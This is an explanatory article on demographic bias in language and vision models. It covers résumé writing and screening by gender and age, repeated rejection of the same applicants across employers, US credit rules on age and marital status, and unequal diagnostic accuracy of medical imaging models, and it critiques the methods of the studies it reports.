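Applicants increasingly ask a language model to write the CV that the employer's model will score, so bias can enter at either step. A team at Bocconi University in Milan studied both steps in *Automating inequality?*, which the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) published online on November 16, 2026. The team had publicly registered the experiment in May 2024 as *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*.

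Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) describes an experiment in which six models wrote 35,280 résumés, 60 per model for each of 98 occupations. The researchers randomly assigned a gender in each prompt. After they removed direct references to gender, a classifier could still identify the assigned gender 81% of the time, compared with about half the time for guessing. An employer that deletes names before screening therefore does not remove everything the writing model added because of the applicant's gender.

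Models then scored the résumés and suggested salaries. The gap between men's and women's scores averaged close to zero across all occupations, but women scored lower in some jobs done mostly by men and higher in some done mostly by women.

Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, gives the sizes of the gaps in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026):

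- The scores differed by about 2.7% in the most segregated occupations.
- The recommended salaries differed by 1.6% on average, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000. This is far less than the real gender pay gap.
- In occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, a woman was 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screening.

The importance of the last figure depends on how many men pass. If 50% of men pass, 45.2% of women do, and the selection ratio is 0.90. If 20% of men pass, 15.2% of women do, and the ratio is 0.76.

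The average gap doesn't show this because gaps in different occupations can cancel out. If women score 2.7% lower in half of the occupations and 2.7% higher in the other half, an auditor who looks only at the average will approve a model that treats men and women differently in every occupation. Carrasco Farré thinks audits should check each occupation separately, and that offsetting gaps explain why earlier studies contradicted one another.

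They explain only part of it. Rozado's models preferred women even for jobs that mostly men do, so there was no preference for men to offset the preference for women. In Rozado's experiment, women's lead tended to be larger in professions with more women (a correlation of 0.48). Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi likewise found that women got fewer callbacks in male-dominated occupations and more in those associated with women, and the PNAS study found a similar pattern. But the overall preference was for women in Rozado's experiment, for men in most of Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's models, and for neither in the PNAS study. This combination fits the evidence from OLMo 3, whose post-training increased the number of women in its stories but left the ranking of occupations largely unchanged.

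The PNAS results also varied by model and by whether a name or an explicit statement conveyed gender. More detail about an applicant's education and experience reduced some differences in the writing but did not remove every difference in the scoring. Instructions to be neutral had little effect. All the applicants were fictitious, and the experiment was in English and used the US labour market as its reference, so it cannot be used to estimate how many real women or men have missed an interview.

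Small gaps can also compound within one employer. Suppose applicants face three screenings in a row. Each accepts half of group A, and at each one, group B's scores among those still in the running are again 0.1 standard deviations lower. An applicant from B is then

0.92 × 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.78

times as likely to survive all three as an applicant from A. Each screening satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the whole process does not.

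### An average gap in real hiring

Real hiring data show that an average can hide disparities between jobs. The Stanford-led study *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) used records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers. The records cover about 3.4 million people, 4.2 million applications and 1,746 positions from December 2018 to December 2022.

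Pymetrics screens job applicants with a small model trained for each client, not a foundation model. Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games that measure traits such as appetite for risk and speed of thought. Pymetrics trains the model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 of the client's current employees from those of random people in its database. The model scores each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommends those above 0.5. The tool does not use a language model to read CVs, and the games include no explicit questions about race.

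Across all positions, the tool recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Earlier work by pymetrics had also pooled the data and found no disparity that would attract a regulator's attention. But each employer hires for particular jobs, so Bommasani, Bana and colleagues applied the four-fifths rule to each position that had enough applicants of known race, and required any disparity to be statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

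| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one of them | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most successful one | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The 26% and 15% are shares of applications in the paper, although Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, gives them as shares of applicants. The figures include no comparison with how the same employers would have chosen without the tool, so they do not support the summary's claim that the tools increase racial bias. The researchers also did not test whether game results predict good work, which an employer would have to show to justify the disparity. They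 expect their counts to be too low because about 60% of applicants did not state their race.

New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and its guidance lets vendors give auditors combined data from several employers. A tool could pass an audit of this combined data even if it disadvantages Black applicants in one position in ten.

### The same people rejected everywhere

An applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can usually try another. That is less help if the second employer uses the same software. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), call this problem outcome homogenization, and measure it by comparing how many people every system rejects with how many we would expect if the systems decided independently. If *r₁* to *rₖ* are the rejection rates of *k* employers, then

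H = share of people rejected by all k employers ÷ (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ).

Suppose three employers each reject half of the same 1,000 applicants. If their decisions are unrelated, all three will reject about 125 people (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%), and H is 1. If 200 people get three rejections, H is 1.6. If all three employers use the same model with the same criteria, it rejects the same 500 people each time, and H is 4. In all three cases, each employer rejects half the applicants, so auditing one employer at a time would not reveal the difference.

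H can also be calculated for groups, by using each group's rejection rates instead of each person's results. This version can miss most of the problem. Return to groups A and B, equal in size, with scores 0.1 standard deviations apart. Each of the three employers rejects 50% of A and 54% of B, or 52% overall, so

group H = ½ × (0.50³ + 0.54³) ÷ 0.52³ = 1.004.

This is almost exactly 1 even if all three employers reject the same people. In experiments with US census data, the 2022 study likewise found that outcomes were more homogeneous for individuals than for racial groups.

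H does not show whether a rejection was deserved. *Picking on the Same Person* points out that someone who applies for jobs as a lawyer without passing the bar exam should expect to be rejected everywhere. A high H is most worrying when there is little reason to think the rejected people are unsuitable for every job.

The study tested the effects of sharing training data and of sharing a foundation model. Models trained on the same data generally failed the same people more often than models trained on different samples from the same source. The results for shared foundation models were mixed. In one experiment, models were built to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. The errors of models based on CLIP overlapped less than those of models trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Among systems that shared a foundation model, errors overlapped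 most in both images and text when developers left the shared model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top. They overlapped less when developers retrained the whole model for each task.

An employer that gives a commercial chatbot typed instructions also leaves the model unchanged, so its errors may overlap heavily with those of other employers who do the same. This is only a reasonable guess from the experiments, which used small models from before ChatGPT and did not give them typed instructions.

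The pymetrics data show homogenization in actual hiring. Of the people who applied to four positions, the tool rejected 10% from all four. The average position rejected 41.8% of applications, so independent decisions would give a figure of very roughly

0.418⁴ = 3%.

Of those who applied to ten positions, it rejected 4% from all ten, again more than chance would predict. ("Rejected" here means that the tool did not recommend the applicant. Positions attracted 2,404 applications on average, so a recruiter was unlikely to look at the others.)

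In a few cases the cause was a shared model, since 42 of the models served more than one employer. Usually, employers had different models that used the same information. Applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, and pymetrics reused their results for each new application, so someone who played badly one day applied to every employer with those results for most of a year.

For comparison, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which economists had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The number of applicants whom every employer ignored was close to what independent decisions would produce. The researchers conclude that the extra rejections in the pymetrics data may be distinctive of a single vendor's system. This comparison is limited because the economists deliberately made their fictitious applicants equally appealing.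 Real applicants differ in ability, and several independent employers would tend to reject the weakest of them too. Some of the extra rejections may therefore reflect real differences between applicants.

A simulation addresses part of this doubt. The researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and even the least successful applicant got a recommendation from 52 of them, about 11%. An applicant might still have to apply widely to get a recommendation. When the simulated applicants applied to a more realistic range of positions, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of rejection from all of them below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, they would have needed 10.

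These results are relevant to language models because the main cause, similar judgments of one fixed set of information, is not specific to games. If twenty employers give the same CV to the same model, whatever the model associates with the applicant's name or dialect is present in all twenty evaluations. The effect could be weaker with language models, though, because employers write different instructions, a model may answer the same question differently on another day, and an applicant can rewrite a CV overnight. To measure how much these differences help, researchers would need to follow the same applicants across many employers, and vendors rarely release such data.

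## Age and marital status

Age and marital status differ from race and gender because people routinely move from one group to another. Everyone grows older, and many people marry, divorce or lose a spouse. People who are treated differently at one moment can therefore be treated equally over their lifetimes, as when life insurers charge everyone less at 30 than at 60.

This defence works only if the same rule applies throughout a person's life. Developers replace language models every few months, so a 60-year-old man whom this year's model rates lower because of his age did not benefit from it at 30. The gains and losses also have to be of similar size. A 25-year-old who misses out on a job will usually find another, whereas someone who loses one at 59 may never work again. Finally, age has to affect men and women in the same way. If a model favours women when they are young and men when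 they are old, men have the advantage in the years when senior, better-paid jobs are at stake.

The argument is even weaker for marital status. Not everyone marries, and hardly anyone would marry or stay married to get a loan. A widow who needs credit now is not helped by the better terms she could have had while she was married.

Age and marital status also correlate with facts that a decision may properly use. A 50-year-old usually has more work experience than a 25-year-old, and a married couple often has two incomes. But an employer can read an applicant's experience on the CV, and a lender can ask about income. Once they have these facts, they rarely have a good reason to count age or marriage as well, though they might defend either as a rough substitute if the facts were missing. One exception is a reverse mortgage, a loan that the lender normally recovers when the borrower dies or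 leaves the home. The amount the lender can safely pay out each month depends on how long the borrower is likely to live, and no other information in the file can replace age in estimating that.

### Age in US credit decisions

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, limits how lenders may use an applicant's age. A lender may score age directly if its scoring system is "demonstrably and statistically sound". This requires, among other things, validating the system on the lender's own data and revalidating it often enough to keep its predictions reliable. Any other method counts as a "judgmental system". Under CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a lender using such a system may consider age only to assess something else that bears on creditworthiness.

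Even a sound scoring system may not count age against anyone aged 62 or over. A circular from the New York Fed (1976) illustrated the original proposal with a lender that gives its highest score for age to people of 55 to 60. A 65-year-old would have to score at least as well. In points, the limit works like this:

| Age | Lawful scorecard | Unlawful scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 10 | 10 |
| 30–49 | 20 | 20 |
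| 50–61 | 30 | 30 |
| 62 and over | 30 | 25 |

The lawful scorecard still counts age against a 25-year-old. The lender could also give people over 62 more than 30 points, because the regulation allows lenders to favour them.

In a judgmental system, a loan officer may not refuse an applicant for being 60, but may ask whether the applicant's income will last past retirement until the loan is repaid. An elderly applicant might not qualify for a 30-year mortgage with 5% down, yet qualify with a larger deposit or a shorter term. The lender's reason must be that the loan would outlast the applicant and that selling the house might not cover the debt. Age can also work in an applicant's favour by explaining a short employment history at 22 or a recent change of address after retirement.

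A general language model that reads a loan file and recommends approval or refusal would almost certainly be a judgmental system, unless the lender had validated it against its own loans. The lender may then use age only to help assess a specific element of an individual applicant's creditworthiness. A lender would struggle to show this for a model whose answer shifts when only the age changes, as Claude 2.0's did in Anthropic's test, because nobody can name the element that age was helping to assess.

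### Marriage, children and part-time pay

Under Regulation B, a credit scoring system may not use marital status as a variable, because age is the only protected attribute allowed, according to the commentary in CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). A lender must judge married and unmarried applicants by the same standards, and may not treat joint applicants differently based on whether they are married or seem likely to marry. But it may consider marital status to determine its legal rights, for instance where state law gives a spouse a share in the house that secures the loan.

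Human lenders have broken these rules through ignorance. Consumer Compliance Outlook (2008) describes loan officers who accepted only a spouse as co-applicant on unsecured loans, although their bank had no such policy. The officers had misunderstood Regulation B, and their mistake left unmarried applicants worse off.

The regulation also forbids lenders from assuming that any category of people will have children and so earn less, even if statistics support the assumption. Lenders have to assess part-time wages, alimony and child support from the applicant's actual circumstances. These provisions matter for language models because a model can learn from text to associate young married women with career breaks, and that association is much like the group statistics that lenders are banned from using. A lender that relied on it would have trouble arguing that it had assessed the individual.

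The amendments that took effect in July 2026 left those specific rules in place but removed the effects test. The CFPB now treats a neutral criterion as discriminatory only if someone designed or applied it as a proxy to intentionally help or harm a group. Suppose a model marks down every applicant with a six-year career gap. Mothers are more likely to have one, but a mother complaining under the amended regulation would have to show that the lender intended the criterion to work against women. If the model instead marked her down because her only job was part-time, she could still rely on the rule about income.

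Two other changes affect age and marital status. Regulation B lets lenders run special programmes for people who would otherwise go without credit. For-profit lenders may no longer choose participants by race, colour, national origin or sex. They may still choose by age or marital status, but need evidence that each participant would otherwise have been refused because of that characteristic. The ban on discouraging applicants is now narrower, but it still prohibits a lender from telling a retired man not to bother applying, which a bank's chatbot could easily do.

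The National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) and three other organisations sued over these amendments in May, before the National Urban League's lawsuit in October. They argued that the rule undoes 50 years of fair lending protections. The law blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the four organisations did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and that the written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027. Lenders have to follow the amended rule until a court sets it aside.

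### Younger women and older men

The fullest study of age and gender together is *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, Nature, 2025). They chose age because they could check stereotypes about it against facts. US census data show no systematic age difference between men and women at work, so a source that consistently portrays women as younger misrepresents the workforce.

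Guilbeault and colleagues searched Google Images for 3,495 social categories, from "doctor" to "neighbour", and paid 6,392 people to judge the gender and age of the faces. The women looked younger than the men. To rule out errors by the judges, they also used photographs of celebrities whose birth dates were public. The women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men on the film site IMDb, 5.35 years younger in Google Images and 3.27 years younger on Wikipedia.

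The census is a better comparison than celebrities, who are a poor guide to ordinary jobs, but its figures combining age and gender cover only five broad industries. In three of them (sales, services, and production and transport), women were older than men in every census year examined, while Google's pictures showed men as older. The age gap was also larger for occupations with higher status and pay, although these correlations were weak (about 0.1).

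The same pattern appears in text. Guilbeault and colleagues measured how closely GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019, associated each of the 3,495 categories with men or women and with young or old people. The two measures correlated at 0.87. "Intern" and "secretary" were near the young, female end, and "chairman of the board" was near the old, male end. Eight other models gave similar results. This finding is about roles, and does not by itself show that a model would guess a lower age for a woman than for a man in the same job.

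An experiment with 459 people tested whether the pictures influence beliefs. Some participants searched for images of occupations and then estimated the average age of people in each one, while a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples. Those who picked an image of a woman guessed 1.75 years lower than the control group, and those who picked a man guessed 0.64 years higher. Participants chose their own images, so some of the difference may come from what they already believed. The control group thought the ideal recruit was older in occupations more strongly associated with men.

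### How ChatGPT wrote and rated résumés

Guilbeault and colleagues then tested the guess about individuals directly. In June 2024 they asked ChatGPT, running the now superseded GPT-4o mini, to write résumés for named applicants. They used 16 women's and 16 men's names, matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age that people associate with them:

54 occupations × 32 names × 20 repetitions = 34,560 résumés.

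| | Women's résumés compared with men's |
|---|---|
| Age | 1.6 years younger |
| Graduation | 1.3 years more recent |
| Relevant experience | 0.92 years less |

ChatGPT also wrote 2,700 résumés from prompts that gave no name or gender. Compared with the applicants in these résumés, the women were younger and less experienced, and the men were older and more experienced. When the researchers let ChatGPT choose the applicant's name and gender, the men were still 1.3 years older, so the result did not depend on the particular names.

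The experience gap between women and men is smaller than the age gap. ChatGPT mostly placed women at an earlier career stage, rather than giving them unusually short careers for their age. Most applicants supply their own dates, so this could do the most harm when someone asks for a sample CV or gives few details and keeps what the model fills in.

ChatGPT next rated the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher (a correlation of 0.27), and older men scored highest of all. Young women, however, scored above young men. In the regression, each extra year of age was worth about 0.04 points more to a man than to a woman. Between the ages of 30 and 60, men therefore gained on women by

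30 × 0.04 = 1.2 points.

Most ratings were in the nineties, so a gap of that size would matter mainly at a high cut-off.

Stanford's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women* reports that older men came out ahead even when the résumés started from the same information. However, the finished résumés differed because ChatGPT had invented a different career for each applicant. A 55-year-old's résumé normally describes more experience than a 30-year-old's, so a higher score may be reasonable. The regression controlled for occupation and name but not experience, so it cannot show that ChatGPT would have rated the same résumé differently under another age or gender. Older women also scored higher than younger women, so the disadvantage in the headline is relative to older men.

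Other tests found the opposite effect of age. Claude 2.0 disfavoured people over 60, and the 18 models Chupilkin tested rated applicants described as old slightly below young ones for a loan and a job. Those tests changed only the age in the description, whereas in the résumé experiment experience increased with age. The same model may therefore favour applicants with long careers and still rate them lower for being older.

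An employer cannot separate the effect of age from that of experience by changing only the date of birth on a CV. Ten years of experience looks like a steady career at 32, but at 60 it suggests a late start or 28 years that the CV leaves out. A model whose output questions those years is responding to something a recruiter might also ask about. One solution is to run the test twice, once with the same number of years of experience for each age and once with equally complete careers. If the older applicant does worse in both, experience is an unlikely explanation.

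### What models associate with marriage and divorce

Evidence on marital status is much thinner, and most of it concerns words. Arzaghi, Carichon and Farnadi (2024), in *Understanding Intrinsic Socioeconomic Biases in Large Language Models*, built nearly a million sentences with a gap for a word about money, such as "In the property market, these people are often seen as ...". They replaced "these people" with terms for different groups and measured how probable each model found nine words for poor and nine for rich. Their score, the Poverty Association Ratio, is

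PAR = P(poor words) ÷ (P(poor words) + P(rich words)).

A PAR of 0.5 means that the two sets of words are equally likely.

| Term in the sentence | Falcon 7B | Llama 2 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divorced | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Neutral, such as "people" | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Married | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.57 |

In Falcon, the poor words were about three times as likely as the rich ones after "divorced", and about half as likely after "married". Separated people also scored near the top in these three models. Some of the highest scores came from combining marital status with gender. For example, "single mother" scored 0.85 in Falcon and 0.87 in Llama 2. A fourth model, BERT, scored every marital status at about 0.46. Arzaghi and colleagues warn that BERT chose irrelevant words more often, so its even scores may reflect limited ability more than fairness.

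All four models are old, and PAR does not measure how a model would treat a divorced applicant. A sentence about how people "are often seen" concerns their reputation, so PAR does not quite measure what a model predicts about divorced people's finances either. Arzaghi and colleagues count any departure from 0.5 as bias, but married households have more money on average, so a model with accurate information about household finances would not score every group at 0.5. The scores are a reason to test lending decisions, since an association like this could lower a divorced applicant's chances if the application contains little financial information.

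Associations also vary with culture. Rinki, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *Purdah and Patriarchy*, studied ten South Asian languages, including Hindi, Urdu, Bengali and Tamil. They had one open model, mT0-xxl, write stories, to-do lists and descriptions of hobbies and values for 48 kinds of people, who differed in religion, gender, marital status and number of children. With 70 repetitions, that made

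10 languages × 48 identities × 3 tasks × 70 = 100,800 texts.

Rinki and colleagues translated the texts into English and searched them for 923 words linked to social expectations in research on South Asia. In the stories, married Hindu men were associated with "love" and "happy", divorced and widowed women with "lose", and single Muslim mothers with "isolate". Single men were associated with "lonely" and divorced men with "fight". They conclude that the model's output portrays marriage positively and stigmatises unmarried people, especially women.

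The individual words are better evidence for this than the scores. A text's score rises with the number of listed words it contains and with how rare those words are elsewhere, whether they are flattering or insulting. Married people had the highest average score in to-do lists in the northern, Indo-Aryan languages (0.206, against 0.173 for single people), often because of positive words. Women scored far above men in the same lists (0.307 against 0.043), but much of that came from words such as "clean", "chore" and "housewife". These words show that the model associates women with housework whether or not they are married, and are weaker evidence of a special stigma on unmarried women.

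Yilmaz and Ashqar (2025), in *Towards Equitable AI*, asked ChatGPT for 1,700 advertising slogans for a savings product, 100 for each of 16 target groups and 100 for no particular group. One for divorced people read "Rebuild your nest egg after divorce: Our savings solution for your fresh start!" Among the three marital-status groups, words about empowerment, such as "confidence" and "thrive", were most common in slogans for divorced people, with an adjusted score of 8.1%, compared with 4.9% for single people and 1.0% for married people.

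This is weak evidence of unfairness, because the prompt asked for a slogan aimed at each group. The published figures are also doubtful. In the table, divorced people see the most words about a product's benefits, but Yilmaz and Ashqar write elsewhere that this group sees the fewest. For all four types of word, women's scores are almost exactly four times men's, and the scores of the three age groups are in the ratio 5:3:2. Real word counts would be very unlikely to be this regular.

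### Decisions about married and unmarried people

None of these three studies asked a model to approve a loan, choose a job applicant or let a flat. The large audits that did so have mostly left out marital status. Bowen and colleagues varied race and gender in mortgage files, Chupilkin's five attributes did not include marriage, and Gaebler and colleagues deleted mentions of husbands and wives from the teaching applications. Keita and colleagues came closest by varying the titles "Mrs." and "Ms." on résumés, which changed the salary estimates of one model in five.

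Veldanda and colleagues (2023) tested pregnancy and parental leave a little more directly in *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* They added these details to résumés and had early versions of GPT, Bard, Claude and Llama match each résumé to a type of job. Race and gender made little difference, but pregnancy affected the results of some models. Pregnancy has no bearing on whether a résumé belongs to a teacher or a builder, so this is a failure of equal treatment. However, matching a résumé to an occupation differs from deciding whom to hire, and all of these models are long out of date.

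A simple but useful lending test would change only the applicants' marital status. If one person earns $60,000 and applies alone, the recommendation should be the same whether the file says "unmarried" or "married", because no spouse has promised to repay. Next, two people who earn $40,000 each would apply together, first as a married couple and then as an unmarried one. Regulation B requires the lender to treat these two applications alike. If the model favours the married applicant only when the file omits savings and debts, it is probably inferring wealth from marital status, much as GPT-4 inferred house prices from a seller's name.

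### What marital status reveals

The tester would also have to check what else the changed words imply about the person. "Widow" suggests an older woman, and "maternity leave" identifies a mother. A man who mentions his husband reveals his sexual orientation. So does a civil partnership registered in England before the end of 2019, because until then only same-sex couples could have one. Changing "wife" to "husband" in a man's file leaves his marital status the same and instead tests how the model treats gay men.

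US lenders are supposed to see little information about marital status. On an application for unsecured credit in one person's name, a lender may ask about marital status only if the applicant lives in a community property state or relies on property in one to repay. In these states, spouses generally share what either acquires during the marriage. For other credit, according to the FDIC, a federal bank regulator, the form may use only the words "married", "unmarried" and "separated". "Unmarried" covers single, divorced and widowed people, so a form that follows the rule should never describe anyone as divorced.

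Lenders can learn an applicant's marital status even when they don't ask about it. The CFPB lets them ask whether an applicant has to pay alimony, which may reveal a divorce. They may also ask for other names under which the applicant has had credit, and a second surname often belongs to a woman who has married or divorced. In BankersOnline's *Reg B* (2008), a reader asked about an applicant who had signed a credit card form "Mrs. Ethel Jones". The reply said the credit union had done nothing wrong, provided it had not asked about her marital status and did not take it into account. A loan officer can try to disregard a title, but a lender that gives the form to a language model would first have to remove "Mrs." and look for other clues to marital status.

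## Unequal accuracy and unequal help

Most of the tests described so far measure whether a model favors one group over another. A model can also disadvantage people without favoring anyone, for example by missing pneumonia more often in one group of patients than in another, or by giving one user worse advice than another about the same job offer.

### How error gaps arise

Medical imaging has the best evidence on error gaps between groups, because doctors can check the model's answers. Researchers have identified at least 29 sources of bias in imaging, according to *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*. Three of them also matter outside medicine.

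The simplest is a shortage of examples. Training lowers a model's average error over all its data, so a small group has little influence on the result. If 95% of the images come from group A and 5% from group B, then

average error = 0.95 × error in A + 0.05 × error in B.

If group A makes up 95% of the training data and group B 5%, a change that cuts A's error rate by one percentage point and raises B's by ten still lowers the average error rate, because A's improvement lowers it by 0.95 points and B's decline raises it by only 0.5. The shortage of data from B does less harm if a disease looks the same in both groups, since what the model learns from A then works for B.

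Queiroz, Carlos and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis*, reviewed the large datasets available for training these models, which contain about 74 million images. Most come from rich countries, and large datasets from Africa are absent. Half of the 24 datasets they list record nothing about patients' age, sex or race, and only four record race. Without this information, developers cannot balance a dataset by race or look for racial gaps in it. Several influential studies of these models did not measure fairness.

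Another cause is that the labels marking which training images show disease may be less accurate for one group. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) gives the example of a language model that extracts diagnoses from radiology reports and makes more mistakes when the reports are in a different language.

*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) tested how mislabelling one group's cases affects a model. The researchers took several sets of medical images, relabelled a random 25% of one group's positive cases as negative, and trained some models on the altered labels and others on the original ones. They also used the AUC to measure how easily a model could tell the groups apart. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random member of the group than to a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing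 and 1 is perfect.

When the AUC for telling the groups apart was below 0.9, the wrong labels did no statistically significant harm, because the model had to use one rule for everyone and most of the labels behind that rule were correct. When the groups were easier to tell apart, accuracy fell more for the mislabelled group, because the model could learn a separate, wrong rule for it.

Flawed labels do not explain every gap in accuracy between groups. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) examined CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, and found that radiologists generally disagreed little, and at similar rates across groups. The model's performance still varied, especially by race. This is only partial evidence that the labels were sound, because radiologists who agree can all be wrong in the same way.

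The third cause is that the same feature can mean different things in different groups. In an example from *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024), doctors diagnose one group later, so the same disease looks more severe in that group's images. A model trained mainly on advanced cases from that group may then miss an early one. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) adds that biological differences can also change how a disease looks, and that it may not be equally easy to detect in every group. An error gap is therefore a reason to investigate, but not proof that a better model could have closed it.

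### Missed disease on chest X-rays

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, looked for these gaps in CheXzero, a foundation model trained on chest X-rays and their written reports. They used about 859,000 images from five public collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

They focused on underdiagnosis, where the model classifies a sick patient as healthy, because this mistake can delay treatment. Requiring the same underdiagnosis rate in every group amounts to equal opportunity, which is one of the two conditions of equalized odds.

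On 666 X-rays from CheXpert, the model detected three conditions at least as well as board-certified radiologists, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94, but its performance varied more between demographic groups than theirs did. In the largest dataset, from a Boston hospital, it underdiagnosed women, Black patients and people aged 18 to 40 more often than others, and Black women even more often. Among women, underdiagnosis rates differed by about 20 percentage points between those aged 18 to 40 and those over 80.

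The researchers examined 48 findings in the Spanish collection. Underdiagnosis differed by more than 5 points between men and women for 31 of them, and by more than 20 points between the youngest adults and the oldest patients for 45. The largest sex gap was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules. One age gap, for a breathing tube in the neck, was 100 points, which means the model missed every case in one age group and none in the other. Only 163 images showed such a tube, so the figure probably rests on very few young patients.

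The comparison with radiologists is also less certain than it looks. Some of the published p-values are smaller than 10⁻²⁰⁰, which no test on 666 images could justify. They probably come from treating 1,000 random resamplings of the same images as separate evidence. In an earlier version of the paper, *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024), the researchers acknowledge that few radiologists took part and that image quality varied.

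Yang and colleagues suspect that demographic information encoded in the model contributes to the gaps. They could predict from the model's internal representations of 480 X-rays whether a patient was female (AUC 0.92), aged 18 to 40 (0.94) or Black (0.78). Three radiologists who looked at the same images did barely better than guessing on race. These results show that the model encodes this information, but not that it uses it in its diagnoses.

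### One threshold for everyone

They also found that the groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms, which points to a different explanation. A model that was simply worse at reading one group's X-rays would tend to make more mistakes of both kinds.

A shared threshold can produce this pattern. Suppose a model scores each X-ray for signs of disease, and a hospital follows up every score above 1. In both groups, scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and sick patients average 2 points more than healthy ones. But group B's averages are 0.3 lower than group A's for both sick and healthy patients.

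| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, sick patients | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Average score, healthy patients | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Sick patients missed | 15.9% | 24.2% |
| Healthy patients followed up | 15.9% | 9.7% |

The model separates sick patients from healthy ones equally well in groups A and B, so its AUC is the same for both. But it misses 1.5 times as many sick patients in B as in A, because the decision threshold suits A better.

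*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) attributes the gaps to the shared threshold, after comparing patients within the same hospital, X-ray view and age band. It also describes earlier work in which some gaps shrank after researchers adjusted test sets for age, race and how common the disease was. In another study, choosing a separate threshold for each X-ray view reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis. Very ill patients often have their X-rays taken in bed, from a different direction, so a difference between views can look like a difference between races. This explanation doesn't help the patients whose disease the model missed, but it does affect the remedy, because collecting more images of them would not correct a badly placed threshold.

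Comparing accuracy across recorded characteristics such as sex can also miss the worst errors. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) instead searched for groups of images on which a model did badly. Accuracy in the groups it found ranged from 61% to 92%. In one group, the model detected 98.4% of enlarged hearts but correctly cleared only 1.7% of patients without one, because it flagged almost everyone.

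### The same scan under another description

*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues, 2026) tests whether changing a patient's stated race or sex affects a model's diagnostic accuracy. The team gave 286 published teaching cases to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, varying whether each patient was described as Asian, Black, Hispanic or white, and as male or female. The models received either the images or a written description of them. With the written description, GPT-5's accuracy ranged from 80.5% to 82.3% across the stated races and sexes.

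Horiuchi and colleagues conclude that the models are biased, but they did not correct for the number of tests, and they found about as many significant differences as chance alone would produce. Ten of the 216 comparisons between racial groups were significant at the 5% level, when about eleven would be expected by chance. Four of the comparisons between the sexes were significant, which is also about the number expected by chance.

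This is compatible with the X-ray findings. Horiuchi and colleagues kept each scan the same and changed a few words, so their test could detect a reaction to the word "Black" but not whether a model reads Black patients' scans less accurately. A hospital that runs only the word-swapping test would miss the kind of gap that Yang and colleagues found.

### Judgements from a face

A model can also be wrong about people in every group. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested eight image-and-text models on 1,505 photographs of faces, with 69 questions about each photograph covering hiring, law and healthcare. Many of the questions cannot be answered from a photograph, such as whether the person is in pain or is more likely to be a police officer or a suspect, so the correct choice is "Cannot tell". Other questions include the facts needed to answer them, for example that a candidate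 meets every requirement.

Across the 38 multiple-choice questions, average accuracy was 82% in hiring, 60% in law and 57% in healthcare. When it should have declined to answer, Llama 3.2 Vision guessed at a role or status 99% of the time. This rate differed by only 0.7 percentage points between groups, so the model would have scored well on a test that measured only such differences.

A small gap in percentage points can also be a large relative difference. In hiring, Qwen2.5-VL gave the unfavourable answer for 3.5% of men and 0.8% of women. The gap is only 2.7 points, but the rate for men is more than four times the rate for women.

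The other 31 questions required a written answer, such as a recruiter's note about the candidate. Khazaie and colleagues report that, in hiring, the average share of these answers that showed bias was 21.5% for people aged 60 to 65 and 15.8% for those under 30. It was 18.6% for men and 15.1% for women.

| Model | Multiple-choice answers correct | Hiring answers flagged, under 30 | Hiring answers flagged, 60 to 65 |
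|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 93.8% | 14.8% | 25.9% |
| InternVL3 | 88.1% | 7.6% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 85.7% | 9.2% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.1% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 65.8% | 16.4% | 25.6% |
| CogVLM | 62.3% | 33.0% | 34.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 35.0% | 24.1% | 22.6% |
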